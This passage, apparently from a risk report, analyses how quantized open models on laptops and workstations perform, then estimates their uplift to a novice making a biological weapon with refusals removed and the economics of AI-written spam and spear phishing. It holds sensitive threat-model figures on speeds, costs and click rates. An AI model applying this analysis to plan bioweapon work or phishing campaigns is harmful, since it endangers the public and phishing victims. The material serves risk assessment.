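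Rounding does the most damage where the model already gives several possible next tokens similar probabilities. This is often where it might write "wait" or "but" and start a new line of reasoning. When Lotfi and colleagues made 50 such tokens less likely, reasoning became 12% to 23% shorter on average, usually with no loss of accuracy. Anyone running a model at home can do the same. Alimaskina and colleagues got a larger improvement by detecting loops. Their software stops a looping model and takes the answer it had already reached, or reruns the question at 16 bits if it hadn't reached one. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 17% to 74%, but the reruns need a machine that can run the uncompressed model, and anyone with such a machine may not need the 2-bit version.

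### Longer reasoning uses up the speed gain

This lengthening is called token inflation. In one of the milder 3-bit cases, Lotfi and colleagues found that GPTQ made the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH-500 32% longer, while accuracy fell from 85.6% to 71.6%. With AWQ, the reasoning became 4.5 times as long. Lian and colleagues found less inflation in larger models. Across six reasoning benchmarks, their 30-billion-parameter model's average increase was 4% to 14% at 4 bits and 19% to 60% at 3 bits. The 4-bit range excludes plain rounding, which caused a 43% increase.

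Suppose the original model writes N tokens at speed s₀. The quantized model writes i times as many, at speed s. Its effective time is

N × i / s

while the original takes N / s₀. Quantization therefore saves time only if s/s₀, the gain in speed, is larger than the inflation factor i.

Alimaskina and colleagues measured effects in both directions. On the easy tests, where 2-bit Qwen3-32B stayed accurate, its average reasoning grew from 861 tokens to 1,027, so i is 1.19. The model wrote 23 tokens per second at 16 bits and about 70 at 2 bits, so the time per question fell from 861/23 = 37 seconds to 1,027/70 = 15 seconds.

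On tests where the 2-bit model's generation became unstable, average output length rose from 1,792 tokens to 12,222, a factor of 6.8. Most of those cases involve Qwen3-8B, which speeds up only from 79 tokens per second to about 128. At those speeds, the 2-bit model takes 95 seconds to finish an output of average length, up from 23 seconds before quantization, even though it generates each token faster.

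Even a slight increase in answer length can cancel a modest speedup. Lian and colleagues timed a 4-bit version of the 4-billion-parameter model on a set of reasoning problems, and it took 292 seconds against 285 for the original, although 4-bit weights normally raise generation speed by 20% to 40%. On the workstation, 4-bit experts made DeepSeek only 30% faster. If quantization made a 2,000-token answer 10% longer, the answer would still take less time, 79 seconds instead of 93. If it made answers more than 30% longer, they would take more time than before, and the owner would do better not to quantize the model.

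Wrong answers also add time. With inflation included, the average time per success for someone who can retry is N × i / (s × p), where p is again the chance of success. On MATH-500, the 3-bit GPTQ model's longer reasoning and lower accuracy together raise the time per right answer by 58% at any given speed.

### Agents at 4, 3 and 2 bits

Quantization should hurt a long agent run more than a single answer, because small losses in accuracy compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake 61% of the time, but at 98% per step this falls to 36%. This calculation is too pessimistic for work with good feedback, because an agent that runs its code and sees an error message can correct the mistake.

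Feedback from running code seems to be enough to offset the accuracy lost at 4 bits. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four coding models of 7 to 32 billion parameters 115 programming-competition problems and a tool for running Python. None lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits. But even the unquantized models solved only 5% to 14% of the problems, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss, and the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 13.9% to about 11%. Quantization also changed how the smallest model solved problems. Over three runs, the unquantized version solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running some, while the version quantized with AWQ solved none without running code and 25 after running some.

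Quantizing to 3 bits lowers quality much more than quantizing to 4. On tasks that take several rounds of tool use, the 30-billion-parameter model Lian and colleagues tested scored 55.9% at 16 bits, 54.1% at 4 and 47.3% at 3. The 4-billion-parameter model did about as well at 4 bits as at 16, but fell from 50.9% to 31.4% at 3. The larger model's 3-bit version made the same number of tool calls as the original but wrote 24% more reasoning.

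Below 3 bits, small agents mostly stop working. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters on 67 tasks that combined Polish requests with five weather tools. Going from 3 bits to 2 cut the best model's completion rate from 72% to 4.5%, and the other two models' rates from 46% to 15% and from 22% to 1.5%. At 2 bits, the 11-billion-parameter model mostly invented an answer at the first step, while the 7-billion-parameter model's failed attempts ran for about 9,000 tokens. Size alone doesn't prevent failure, since Woods's 397-billion-parameter Qwen model also lost its tool calling at 2 bits.

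Better compression methods may lower the bit-width below which agents fail. *RTAQ* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that in mixture-of-experts models of 30 to 80 billion parameters, about 2% of the experts are unusually active just before the model stops reasoning. With those experts kept at 3 bits and an average of about 2 bits across all experts, the models retained 94% to 98% of their accuracy on reasoning and coding tests, and their reasoning stayed roughly the same length. Those tests didn't involve agents, but Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, reports agent results from November 2026. Its "1-bit" version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 54.0% on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, and 68.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. These scores are far from the collapse Prejzner saw, so a rule that agents fail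 below 3 bits would be out of date for recent, carefully compressed models.

### What this means for Kimi K3 on a laptop

Nearly all the controlled comparisons use models of 0.6 to 80 billion parameters, while K3 has 2,780 billion. Nobody appears to have published a task benchmark for the laptop version. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's page for K3, the engine's developer puts the error in the experts' weights at 19.4% for 3 bits and 15.2% for 4 bits. The 3-bit error lies between the two errors in the invented example, but it can't be converted into a number of wrong answers because, as Zhou and colleagues show, the harm depends on whether the errors line up with the inputs a task produces and whether later layers amplify them.

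*WARP*'s documentation reports that the model's final outputs match a reference program's to within a few millionths. Agreement that close is possible only if the reference uses the same compressed weights. The match is therefore good evidence that the engine does its arithmetic correctly, but it doesn't show how much the compression reduced the model's quality.

K3 may hold up well under quantization because it is large and because Moonshot AI trained its experts to work at low precision. But that training was for the 4-bit format in which the experts ship, and the laptop version compresses them further. The rest of the model had no such training. When marcobambini cut that part from 4 bits to 3, output quality collapsed, so even a model this large can have parts that don't tolerate lower precision.

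Other compressed versions of K3 give some indirect evidence:

- Unsloth's *Kimi K3* compares the most likely next token with the original's. The two agree 90.4% of the time for an 861 GB version and 78.9% for a 594 GB version. (The laptop version is larger than both, at about 1,054 GB, but uses a different method.) Many disagreements are harmless, because several next words are often equally good.
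- Unsloth also found that another group's 725 GB version was about 45 times worse than its own 711 GB version at predicting text, so file size is a poor guide to quality.
- *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* gives a rounding loss of 0.043 at 4 bits, 0.18 at 3 and 0.45 at 2. The step from 4 bits to 3 makes the loss about four times as large.

The closest thing to a task score comes from an older, related model. *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF* reports that a version of that trillion-parameter model at about 3.2 bits per weight scored 77.3% on the Aider polyglot test, which covers coding in several languages. A 3-bit model of this size can still write working programs.

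We can reasonably assume that the laptop version of K3 still answers single questions well, including fairly hard ones, with somewhat more errors than the original. Long agent runs on it are unproven. At 4 bits or more, quality should drop little for either kind of work, and a workstation running an unreduced model avoids the loss entirely.

Hard single answers will take longer than 101 minutes, though, because K3 always reasons before it answers, according to Unsloth. On graduate-level science questions, Lian and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 6,071 tokens of reasoning, and 7,233 after GPTQ reduced it to 3 bits. If K3 also needed 7,233, a laptop would spend about six hours reasoning before it began the 2,000-token answer, including about one hour on the tokens added by quantization.

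## Advice to someone trying to make a biological weapon

In this threat model, a novice with little or no laboratory training wants to make a biological weapon. A model on the novice's own machine, with its refusals removed, helps plan the work and later helps find out why an experiment failed. The project takes weeks or months, and six hours of reasoning is a short wait when an experiment takes two weeks.

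Researchers have run several trials to test whether AI provides uplift to someone trying to make a biological weapon, with mixed results. Uplift here means a higher chance of causing harm than other available tools would give. Nobody appears to have tested whether slow hardware would remove that uplift, but one trial recorded enough about how people used the models to allow an estimate.

### The case that laboratory work sets the pace

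A set of instructions and some help with failed experiments might come to a few thousand tokens. That is a trivial amount of inference, and laboratory work is slow for reasons that have nothing to do with computers. If the person waits for the model before starting each attempt, the average time per success is

(N/s + W) / p

where W is the laboratory time for one attempt and, as before, the model writes N tokens at speed s for an attempt that succeeds with probability p.

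As a made-up example, suppose each attempt takes 14 days in the laboratory and has a one-in-four chance of success, and the model writes 8,000 tokens per attempt. Success would then take an average of 57 days at laptop speed and 56 at workstation speed, so a machine 65 times as fast saves one day. Doubling the chance of success per attempt would save about 28 days.

This argument is sound if N is small enough that N/s stays well below W, the questions can wait, and a model the person can run privately is good enough to raise p. The third assumption is the hardest to establish.

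### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest test of whether AI raises p took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research organization Active Site gave 153 novices five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless stand-ins and were not physically connected. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked.

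Of the 153 participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

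Nine successes are too few to measure the effect of AI precisely. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect, but only weak evidence about whether there was a moderate one.

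Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

The AI group also got further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% compared with 62.5%).

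Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Novices gained far more at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for problems that people can solve without a laboratory. Ten novices from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, some with AI and some without. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks, which allowed up to 13 hours.

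Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had scores from human experts, the novices with AI beat the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not making full use of them.

The 4.16 ratio measures accuracy on questions and the 1.42 ratio measures success at physical tasks, so the first doesn't mean three times as much uplift as the second. But the contrast is too large to dismiss, and a difference in model age can't explain it, because both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

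Model quality does seem to matter over a longer period. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites two older studies of planning, which is also desk work. OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and found at most a mild gain that was not statistically significant. RAND had teams write attack plans with and without AI and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Large gains in written work appeared only with later models, so the older studies were a poor guide to those models. A result from mid-2025 may be just as poor a guide to models from late 2026.

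### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but the novice still has to recognize them. If this is the main barrier, generating more tokens, or generating them faster, won't help much.

The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the Active Site transcripts and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio (a biosecurity research group) and RAND for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They looked at the DNA-assembly task, in which participants first had to choose materials and a method, a step they could do entirely at a computer.

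Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Since only 12 finished the task, poor hands-on skill looked like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives, with the right ones among them. The notebooks record what each person actually used in a final attempt:

- 17 never requested materials.
- 31 used materials or a method that could not have worked.
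- 17 had a workable plan and still failed.
- 12 had a workable plan and succeeded.

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%. If all 60 who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 would have finished, or 32%, compared with the internet group's 18%. The 32% figure is a generous estimate of what better advice could do, because the people who found a workable plan may have been more capable.

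Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that 2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That is reasonable, but they reread old transcripts and did not run a laboratory trial of people using 2026 models.

Current models still make many planning errors. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan DNA-assembly experiments from start to finish. The best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable protocol 27% of the time. Failed plans usually read as complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could see the mistakes.

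Retrying is a poor remedy here. If every attempt had an independent 27% chance, ten attempts would solve 96% of the tasks, but Astra solved only 36 of the 50, or 72%, because some tasks are too hard for it. A novice would also have to work out which of the ten plans was right, and the only sure way is to try them in the laboratory. Each wrong plan adds another W to the formula above.

Researchers also disagree about how long the hands-on part takes to learn. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists, argues that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty, and that expert judgment is a real barrier but basic laboratory skill is a weak one. The paper estimates that a person working alone can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, and can learn to run a whole procedure and spot common failures in weeks to months.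 It says that diagnosing a failure that no document covers takes years of experience.

The Active Site results partly support this view. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks, well above what the team had expected for a task known to rely on touch and visual judgment. But more than 90% of each group failed to complete the core sequence, even though they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attempt would require. The trial also split the work into separate tasks, some of them easier than in a real attempt.

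Automation could reduce the hands-on work. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write scripts for a liquid-handling robot, and in three laboratory experiments the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences. The person would still need a robot and a laboratory, but not fast inference, because the model could take all night to write a script without delaying the work.

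These explanations have different consequences for hardware. Poor hands and missing materials limit a novice equally at any speed. If wrong advice is the obstacle, a stronger model or longer reasoning could raise p, and both tend to be slow on a private machine. (Ord makes a related point, that extra inference is most worthwhile on rare questions with a high value.)

### How many tokens the advice takes

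The Active Site trial is also the best source on how much people ask a model. Over the trial's eight weeks (about 57 days), total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person. A laptop running day and night would take 49 days to generate 1.4 million tokens, so it could have kept up with even the heaviest user. A workstation would take 18 hours.

The paper doesn't specify whether that count includes hidden reasoning, which can be several times as long as the answer.

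The table shows the effect on a daily budget, using the AI group's average of 23 prompts a day. It assumes questions of 300 tokens and answers of 1,000. Those are guesses, but they would give an average user about 900,000 tokens of answers over 39 sessions, which is plausible for a group whose heaviest user reached 1.4 million. The reasoning figures are Lian and colleagues' averages for graduate-level science questions, with the model reduced to 3 bits for the laptop and unreduced for the workstation.

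| Part of one day's use (23 prompts) | Tokens | Time at laptop speed | Time at workstation speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 23,000 | 19 hours | 18 minutes |
| Reading the questions | 6,900 | 4 hours | under a minute |
| Reasoning before each answer | 166,000 (laptop) or 140,000 (workstation) | 5.8 days | 1.8 hours |
| Rereading the whole conversation at every prompt, if the machine doesn't store it | 329,000 | 8.1 days | 3 to 11 minutes |

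Without reasoning, the laptop takes just over 23 hours to answer one day's questions, so it barely keeps up. With reasoning, it takes almost seven days, and the 39 sessions would take about nine months. The workstation answers a day's questions in just over two hours, about half the length of one session.

Starting a fresh conversation for each question avoids most of the time in the last row, even on a machine that doesn't store what it has already read. Images are harder to avoid. An image that took up 1,000 positions in the prompt (another guess) would add 47 minutes at *WARP*'s reading speed. About 60% of the AI group uploaded images.

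With these figures, the trivial-inference argument holds for the workstation but only sometimes for the laptop. An average user who held five sessions a week for two weeks would send 230 prompts. If every prompt required long reasoning, the workstation would take 21 hours to answer them all and the laptop would take 66 days, longer than the 14 days of laboratory work in the invented example. In two weeks, the laptop can answer about 48 such prompts, or three or four a day.

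The trial offers a hint that a novice with 48 careful questions might not do much worse than one with 230. People who used more tokens per session were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But the estimate is very imprecise, so heavy use could have helped a lot or hurt somewhat, and people may have asked more because they were struggling.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, models given each question once, with no conversation, often beat novices who could consult several models for hours. This suggests that long back-and-forth may add little when a question is well posed. But experts wrote the study's questions, and a novice with a failed experiment has to work out what to ask. Getting an answer to a rephrased question takes seconds on a hosted service but another seven hours on the laptop with reasoning, so a novice using the laptop gets far fewer chances to learn how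 to ask good questions.

### Questions in the middle of an experiment

The laptop is too slow for questions that need an answer during a work session. Twenty-three prompts in four hours is about one every ten minutes, and in ten minutes the laptop writes about 200 tokens. A 1,000-token answer takes 50 minutes, even without reasoning. Someone holding a sample who wants to know whether it looks right will have to decide without the model.

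The trial probably exaggerates how much of this live help people need. Participants could use AI only during their sessions and were not allowed to do homework, so they had to ask every question during a session. A person at home could leave questions running overnight. Some of the work also involved long waits. DNA sequencing results, for example, took up to 24 hours, and an answer that arrives the next morning would fit that schedule.

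Slow inference also has no effect on other sources of help, such as YouTube, which participants valued more than any single model, and written manuals.

A smaller model can also answer the urgent questions. On a 128 GB MacBook Pro, the 2-bit DeepSeek V4 Flash writes a 1,000-token answer in 26 seconds, or in three and a half minutes if it reasons at length first. That is fast enough for most pauses in laboratory work. It is less certain that the answer will be good, particularly if the question is about what something looks like. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests models on real laboratory procedures, found open models weaker than the Claude Opus and GPT series on staining and imaging tasks. It also found that models of all kinds are relatively good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence but relatively bad at tasks that need an expert's sense of the most likely or best approach.

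The tolerable reply time, L, is therefore minutes for live help and a day or more for planning and diagnosis. Kimi K3 on a laptop is fast enough only for planning and diagnosis. A trial that randomly delayed the model's answers would measure how much live help matters. The delays would be easy to add to an existing trial design because they need no new laboratory tasks.

### Whether private models know enough biology

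A machine that takes all night to answer is useful only if its answers are good. The largest open models tend to run slowly but are also among the most knowledgeable, so a slow model isn't necessarily a weak one.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 open models on four biology tests that SecureBio developed. In three of them, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model scores only if it picks all the true statements and no false ones. The fourth, World-Class Biology, asks for written answers about research scenarios. The table's expert scores are reference points, and for three of the tests they are somewhat higher than the typical expert's score.

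| Test | Expert reference | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text questions only) | 21.1% | 50.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 60% |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. Smaller and faster models are somewhat less accurate but still beat the experts. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, scored 47.7% on the molecular biology test.

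Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so K3 should be well ahead of the mid-2025 models in both novice studies. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study made novices four times as accurate. If those models are the standard, the objection that private models are too weak has little force.

It applies more strongly to the laptop version of K3. Reflection ran each model at its highest reasoning effort, with up to 65,536 tokens per answer. An answer that used the full allowance would take 51 minutes on the workstation and more than two days on the laptop. The laptop also runs a 3-bit copy, which nobody has tested on biology. Anyone who cuts the reasoning short to save time loses some of the accuracy in the table.

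High scores on these tests are a poor guide to how much a model helps people. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties before the Active Site trial began. In the trial, novices who had o3 did no better on the core tasks than novices who didn't. The test questions are written in precise technical language, and the model is scored on its answers. A novice must also work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong.

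Developers could also lower p at every speed, for instance by filtering hazardous biology out of the model's training data.

### Agents that design DNA

Giving advice takes relatively few tokens. An agent that designs genetic material by itself, running programs and checking the results, needs far more, so slow hardware limits it more than it limits advice.

Liu and colleagues found that every agent they tested beat the median human expert on all three of their benchmark's tasks. Reflection later gave the 13 open models ten DNA-design problems from that benchmark. Three passed on every attempt, and 11 solved every problem at least once in three tries, so this part of the work no longer depends on the best closed models.

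Reflection allowed each attempt up to 800 messages and 2.5 hours. In that time the K3 laptop writes about 3,000 tokens, too few to get far into an attempt. Without the time limit, an attempt that used all 800 messages would include about 400 model turns. If those turns were as long as in Zheng and colleagues' software tasks (155 tokens written and 332 read), the laptop would need 5.4 days and the workstation about 52 minutes. Any hidden reasoning would add to both times.

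Five days is tolerable for someone with months to spend, but a project that needed 100 such runs would take a year and a half on the laptop and under four days on the workstation. Passing the benchmark's automatic checks is only a first step, because nobody made the resulting DNA in a laboratory. A program can check a design's format in seconds, but finding out whether the design works as intended requires experiments, so laboratory work again determines how long the project takes.

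### How much uplift slow hardware could remove

Suppose a novice has a chance b of succeeding without AI, a fast model multiplies that chance by u, and slow hardware preserves a fraction f of the gain. The chance with a slow model is then

b × (1 + f × (u − 1))

The trials are about u, and hardware only affects f. If b is 5% and u is 1.42, as in the pooled Active Site estimate, a fast model raises the chance to 7.1%. Slow hardware that removed half of the gain would lower it to about 6%. If better models had pushed u to 4, a fast one would give 20% and the slow one 12.5%, so a private machine that was a poor substitute for a hosted service would still more than double the novice's chances. (These are chances of finishing one project in an equipped laboratory, and are far higher than the chances of causing an outbreak.)

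For the workstation, f is probably close to 1, because it can answer a full day's questions within a session at full precision. For K3 on a laptop, f is lower, but nobody has measured by how much. The slower speed would mainly limit live help, long agent runs and asking many questions, and would have little effect on planning and overnight diagnosis. Anyone who found the laptop too slow could also switch to a smaller model, and the biology scores suggest the loss in capability would be moderate.

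The value of u for current models is much less certain. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the Active Site trial, says that four new frontier models came out during the trial. It also warns that trials like this one may underestimate what AI can do in practice, since many participants were slow to learn how to use the models well and outsiders can take months to build good tools around a model. The trial may also overestimate it, because the participants had a laboratory and materials and did not have to hide their work.

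Even a large uplift u may not raise the danger proportionally. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. Their estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the Active Site results and one another's forecasts.

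METR proposes running laboratory trials about every six months, and puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. If a trial showed large uplift from a hosted model, the company hosting it could tighten its safeguards the same week. METR's proposal explicitly depends on releases being reversible, but an open-weight release can't be reversed. Reflection assessed Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited" before releasing it, relying in part on the benchmarks above. A later trial could show that this assessment was wrong, but by then copies of the model would already be on private machines.

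## Mass phishing, spam and bot accounts

Spam and most phishing are run for profit. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to hand over passwords, personal data or money. The value of a success, V, is therefore a sum of money, and the test p×V > C applies directly. Operators of bot accounts, which are social media accounts run by software, often have political aims instead, but they also need a lot of text.

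The profit from a campaign of K messages is

profit = K × (p × V − g − d) − R × h

Here p is the chance that a message ends in a payment of V, g is the cost of generating the message, and d is the cost of delivering it. R is the number of people who reply, and h is the labour cost for each of them. A language model can reduce g and h, and it may raise p. It has little effect on d, which depends on mail servers, domain names and spam filters.

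### Spam earns very little per message

In 2008, researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked PCs that sent spam, and redirected some of its links to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days they tracked about 348 million emails for an online pharmacy. Only 28 people tried to buy anything, for a total of about $2,732.

The pharmacy campaign made one sale per 12 million emails, or $7.86 in revenue per million. Spam-for-hire services charged roughly $70 to $100 to deliver a million emails, so anyone who paid that rate would have lost money. The researchers guessed that Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves and sent the emails at little cost.

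With margins this small, writing a new text for each recipient isn't worthwhile. If a model wrote 200 tokens per email at $0.08 per million tokens, the lowest data-centre cost in SemiAnalysis' tests of Kimi K3, a million emails would cost $16 to write, twice what the campaign earned per million. A laptop running K3 would use about $1,260 of electricity per million emails and take some 6,700 years to write the whole campaign.

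But this kind of spam doesn't need new text for each message. Storm filled in templates, and a laptop can generate a template in ten minutes. Generic spam needs a very large number of deliveries but almost no inference, so it works on slow hardware.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that each year spam earned spammers and their advertisers about $200 million worldwide and cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. A defence that adds a tiny cost to every message can therefore prevent a lot of harm. Raising d does this whatever hardware the spammer owns.

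### Why scammers put off most of their readers

In many email scams, someone has to talk to the people who reply, and each person who replies but never pays wastes the scammer's time. Herley argues in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that this is why so many scam emails tell an absurd story. A far-fetched story puts off nearly everyone but the most gullible, so a larger share of those who reply go on to pay. In Herley's model, if people who would pay become ten times rarer, the number a scammer finds can fall by a factor of 1,000.

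Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley has no data on which emails succeed to support his theory. Perhaps beginners send most of the absurd emails because the format is easy to copy, and a few better-written ones make most of the money.

If labour limits how many scams a person can run, a model that can hold the conversation removes that limit. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that one scammer would be able to run hundreds or thousands of cons in parallel.

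In an invented example, a paying victim is worth $1,000 and each conversation takes $20 of a scammer's time. A reply is worth pursuing only if the chance of payment is above 2%. Now suppose a model writes the scammer's side, with 20 messages of 150 tokens, and reads 1,000 tokens of earlier conversation before each one. On the 128 GB MacBook Pro running DeepSeek V4 Flash, this takes under two minutes in total and costs less than a tenth of a cent in electricity. Almost any reply is then worth pursuing. If Herley is right, scam emails should become more believable, because the scammer no longer gains much by driving away the doubtful. (Some reason to filter remains, since a doubtful person may report the scam.)

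Email conversations are also slow enough for private machines. The MacBook would need about 85 minutes a day to send each of 1,000 victims one reply. The same job would take 30 of the smaller laptops running K3, mostly because of the time spent reading. Nobody has shown that V4 Flash is persuasive enough for this, but Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes an experiment in which people texting with an AI trusted it more than a human. This finding matters most for romance fraud.

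### What a phishing email costs to write

Spear phishing, in which each message is tailored to its recipient, earns more per message and uses more inference. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five models write emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, but did not send the emails. To compare cost and speed, they had each model generate 105 samples.

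| Model | Tokens written per email | Seconds per email | Tokens written per second | Success rate | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 208 | 5.3 | 39.5 | 94.3% | 5.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 253 | 2.1 | 120.7 | 77.1% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69 | 0.6 | 110.3 | 78.1% | 0.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 159 | 1.9 | 84.3 | 60.0% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 230 | 16.7 | 13.7 | 66.7% | 25.1 |

The last column divides the time per email by the success rate. There were no victims, so the success rate can't measure how often people fell for the emails. Gemma, with only 7 billion parameters, had the lowest success rate but took less time per success than GPT-4.

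The paper puts the cost of an email at $0.002 to $0.004. That looks too low for GPT-4, whose average email would cost about $0.012 at the prices the paper quotes ($10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written). Even the higher cost is trivial if the email has any real chance of working.

In a survey of 70 people, AI-written phishing emails scored an average of 2.75 out of 5 for suspiciousness, slightly below ordinary office emails (3.11) and well below real phishing emails (4.44). But the real phishing emails came from a database of reported ones, so somebody had already recognised them as phishing. The AI's advantage would probably be smaller against phishing that nobody noticed.

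Llama 3.3, an open model, wrote 230 tokens per email, and that length gives these daily totals:

| Machine and model | Assumed power draw | Emails per day | Electricity per email | Electricity per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB laptop, Kimi K3 | 50 watts | 125 | $0.0015 | $0.18 |
| Workstation, DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 watts | 8,100 | $0.0004 | $3.60 |
| 128 GB MacBook Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100 watts | 14,700 | $0.00002 | $0.36 |

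These figures assume electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and count only the time spent writing. The power draws are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion that the limit is capacity, not price. If a successful email brings in $100, one success in about 69,000 emails pays for the laptop's electricity. At 125 emails a day, the laptop would take a year and a half to write that many.

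The laptop's 125 emails a day is also optimistic. Llama's prompts averaged 521 tokens, which K3 on a laptop takes over 18 minutes to read, on top of the 12 minutes it takes to write the email. Unless the laptop stores the unchanging part of the prompt, the total drops to 48 a day. K3 also reasons before it answers. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per email, the laptop would write 23 a day, without counting any reading time. A workstation generating the same amount of reasoning per email would write about 1,500 a day.

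### A field test with models on private machines

The best evidence on whether recipients click comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's phishing-awareness training. They ran open models on their own hardware because they assumed a real attacker would want to avoid a company's servers.

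Generic emails got 3.9% of recipients to click, whether a person or a model wrote them. Emails personalised by the models got 10.0% to click, and emails personalised by hand got 24.2%. A person who clicks may still notice the trick before typing in a password, so these rates don't measure losses.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report that 54% of participants clicked on fully automated emails, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% in a control group. But the study had only 101 participants, split into four groups. Czybik and colleagues' experiment was about 75 times as large and took place in people's normal working inboxes, so 10% is the safer estimate for a mass campaign.

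The 54% figure is widely repeated. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites industry reports that AI-enabled phishing operations achieve click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Those numbers exactly match the results of Heiding and colleagues, so the industry figure may come from their experiment, an early version of which had been public as a paper since 2024.

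Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalisation at about 3 cents per email, although their total of $150 for 3,310 people works out at 4.5 cents. At 4.5 cents, personalising 100 emails costs $4.50 and yields about six more clicks than a generic email would, or around 74 cents per extra click. Writing the emails by hand, at an assumed $2.50 each, would add another 14 clicks per 100 emails, at about $17 per extra click. A fraudster who expects to make $5 from a click would therefore earn more by using the model, while $500 per click would justify writing the emails by hand or finding a better model.

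Tailored emails also require far more reading than the 230-token figure implies. In this experiment, the models read up to five web pages about each person, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per page, before writing anything. That comes to as many as 20,480 tokens per person. Personalising emails for all 3,310 people with public information would take these times:

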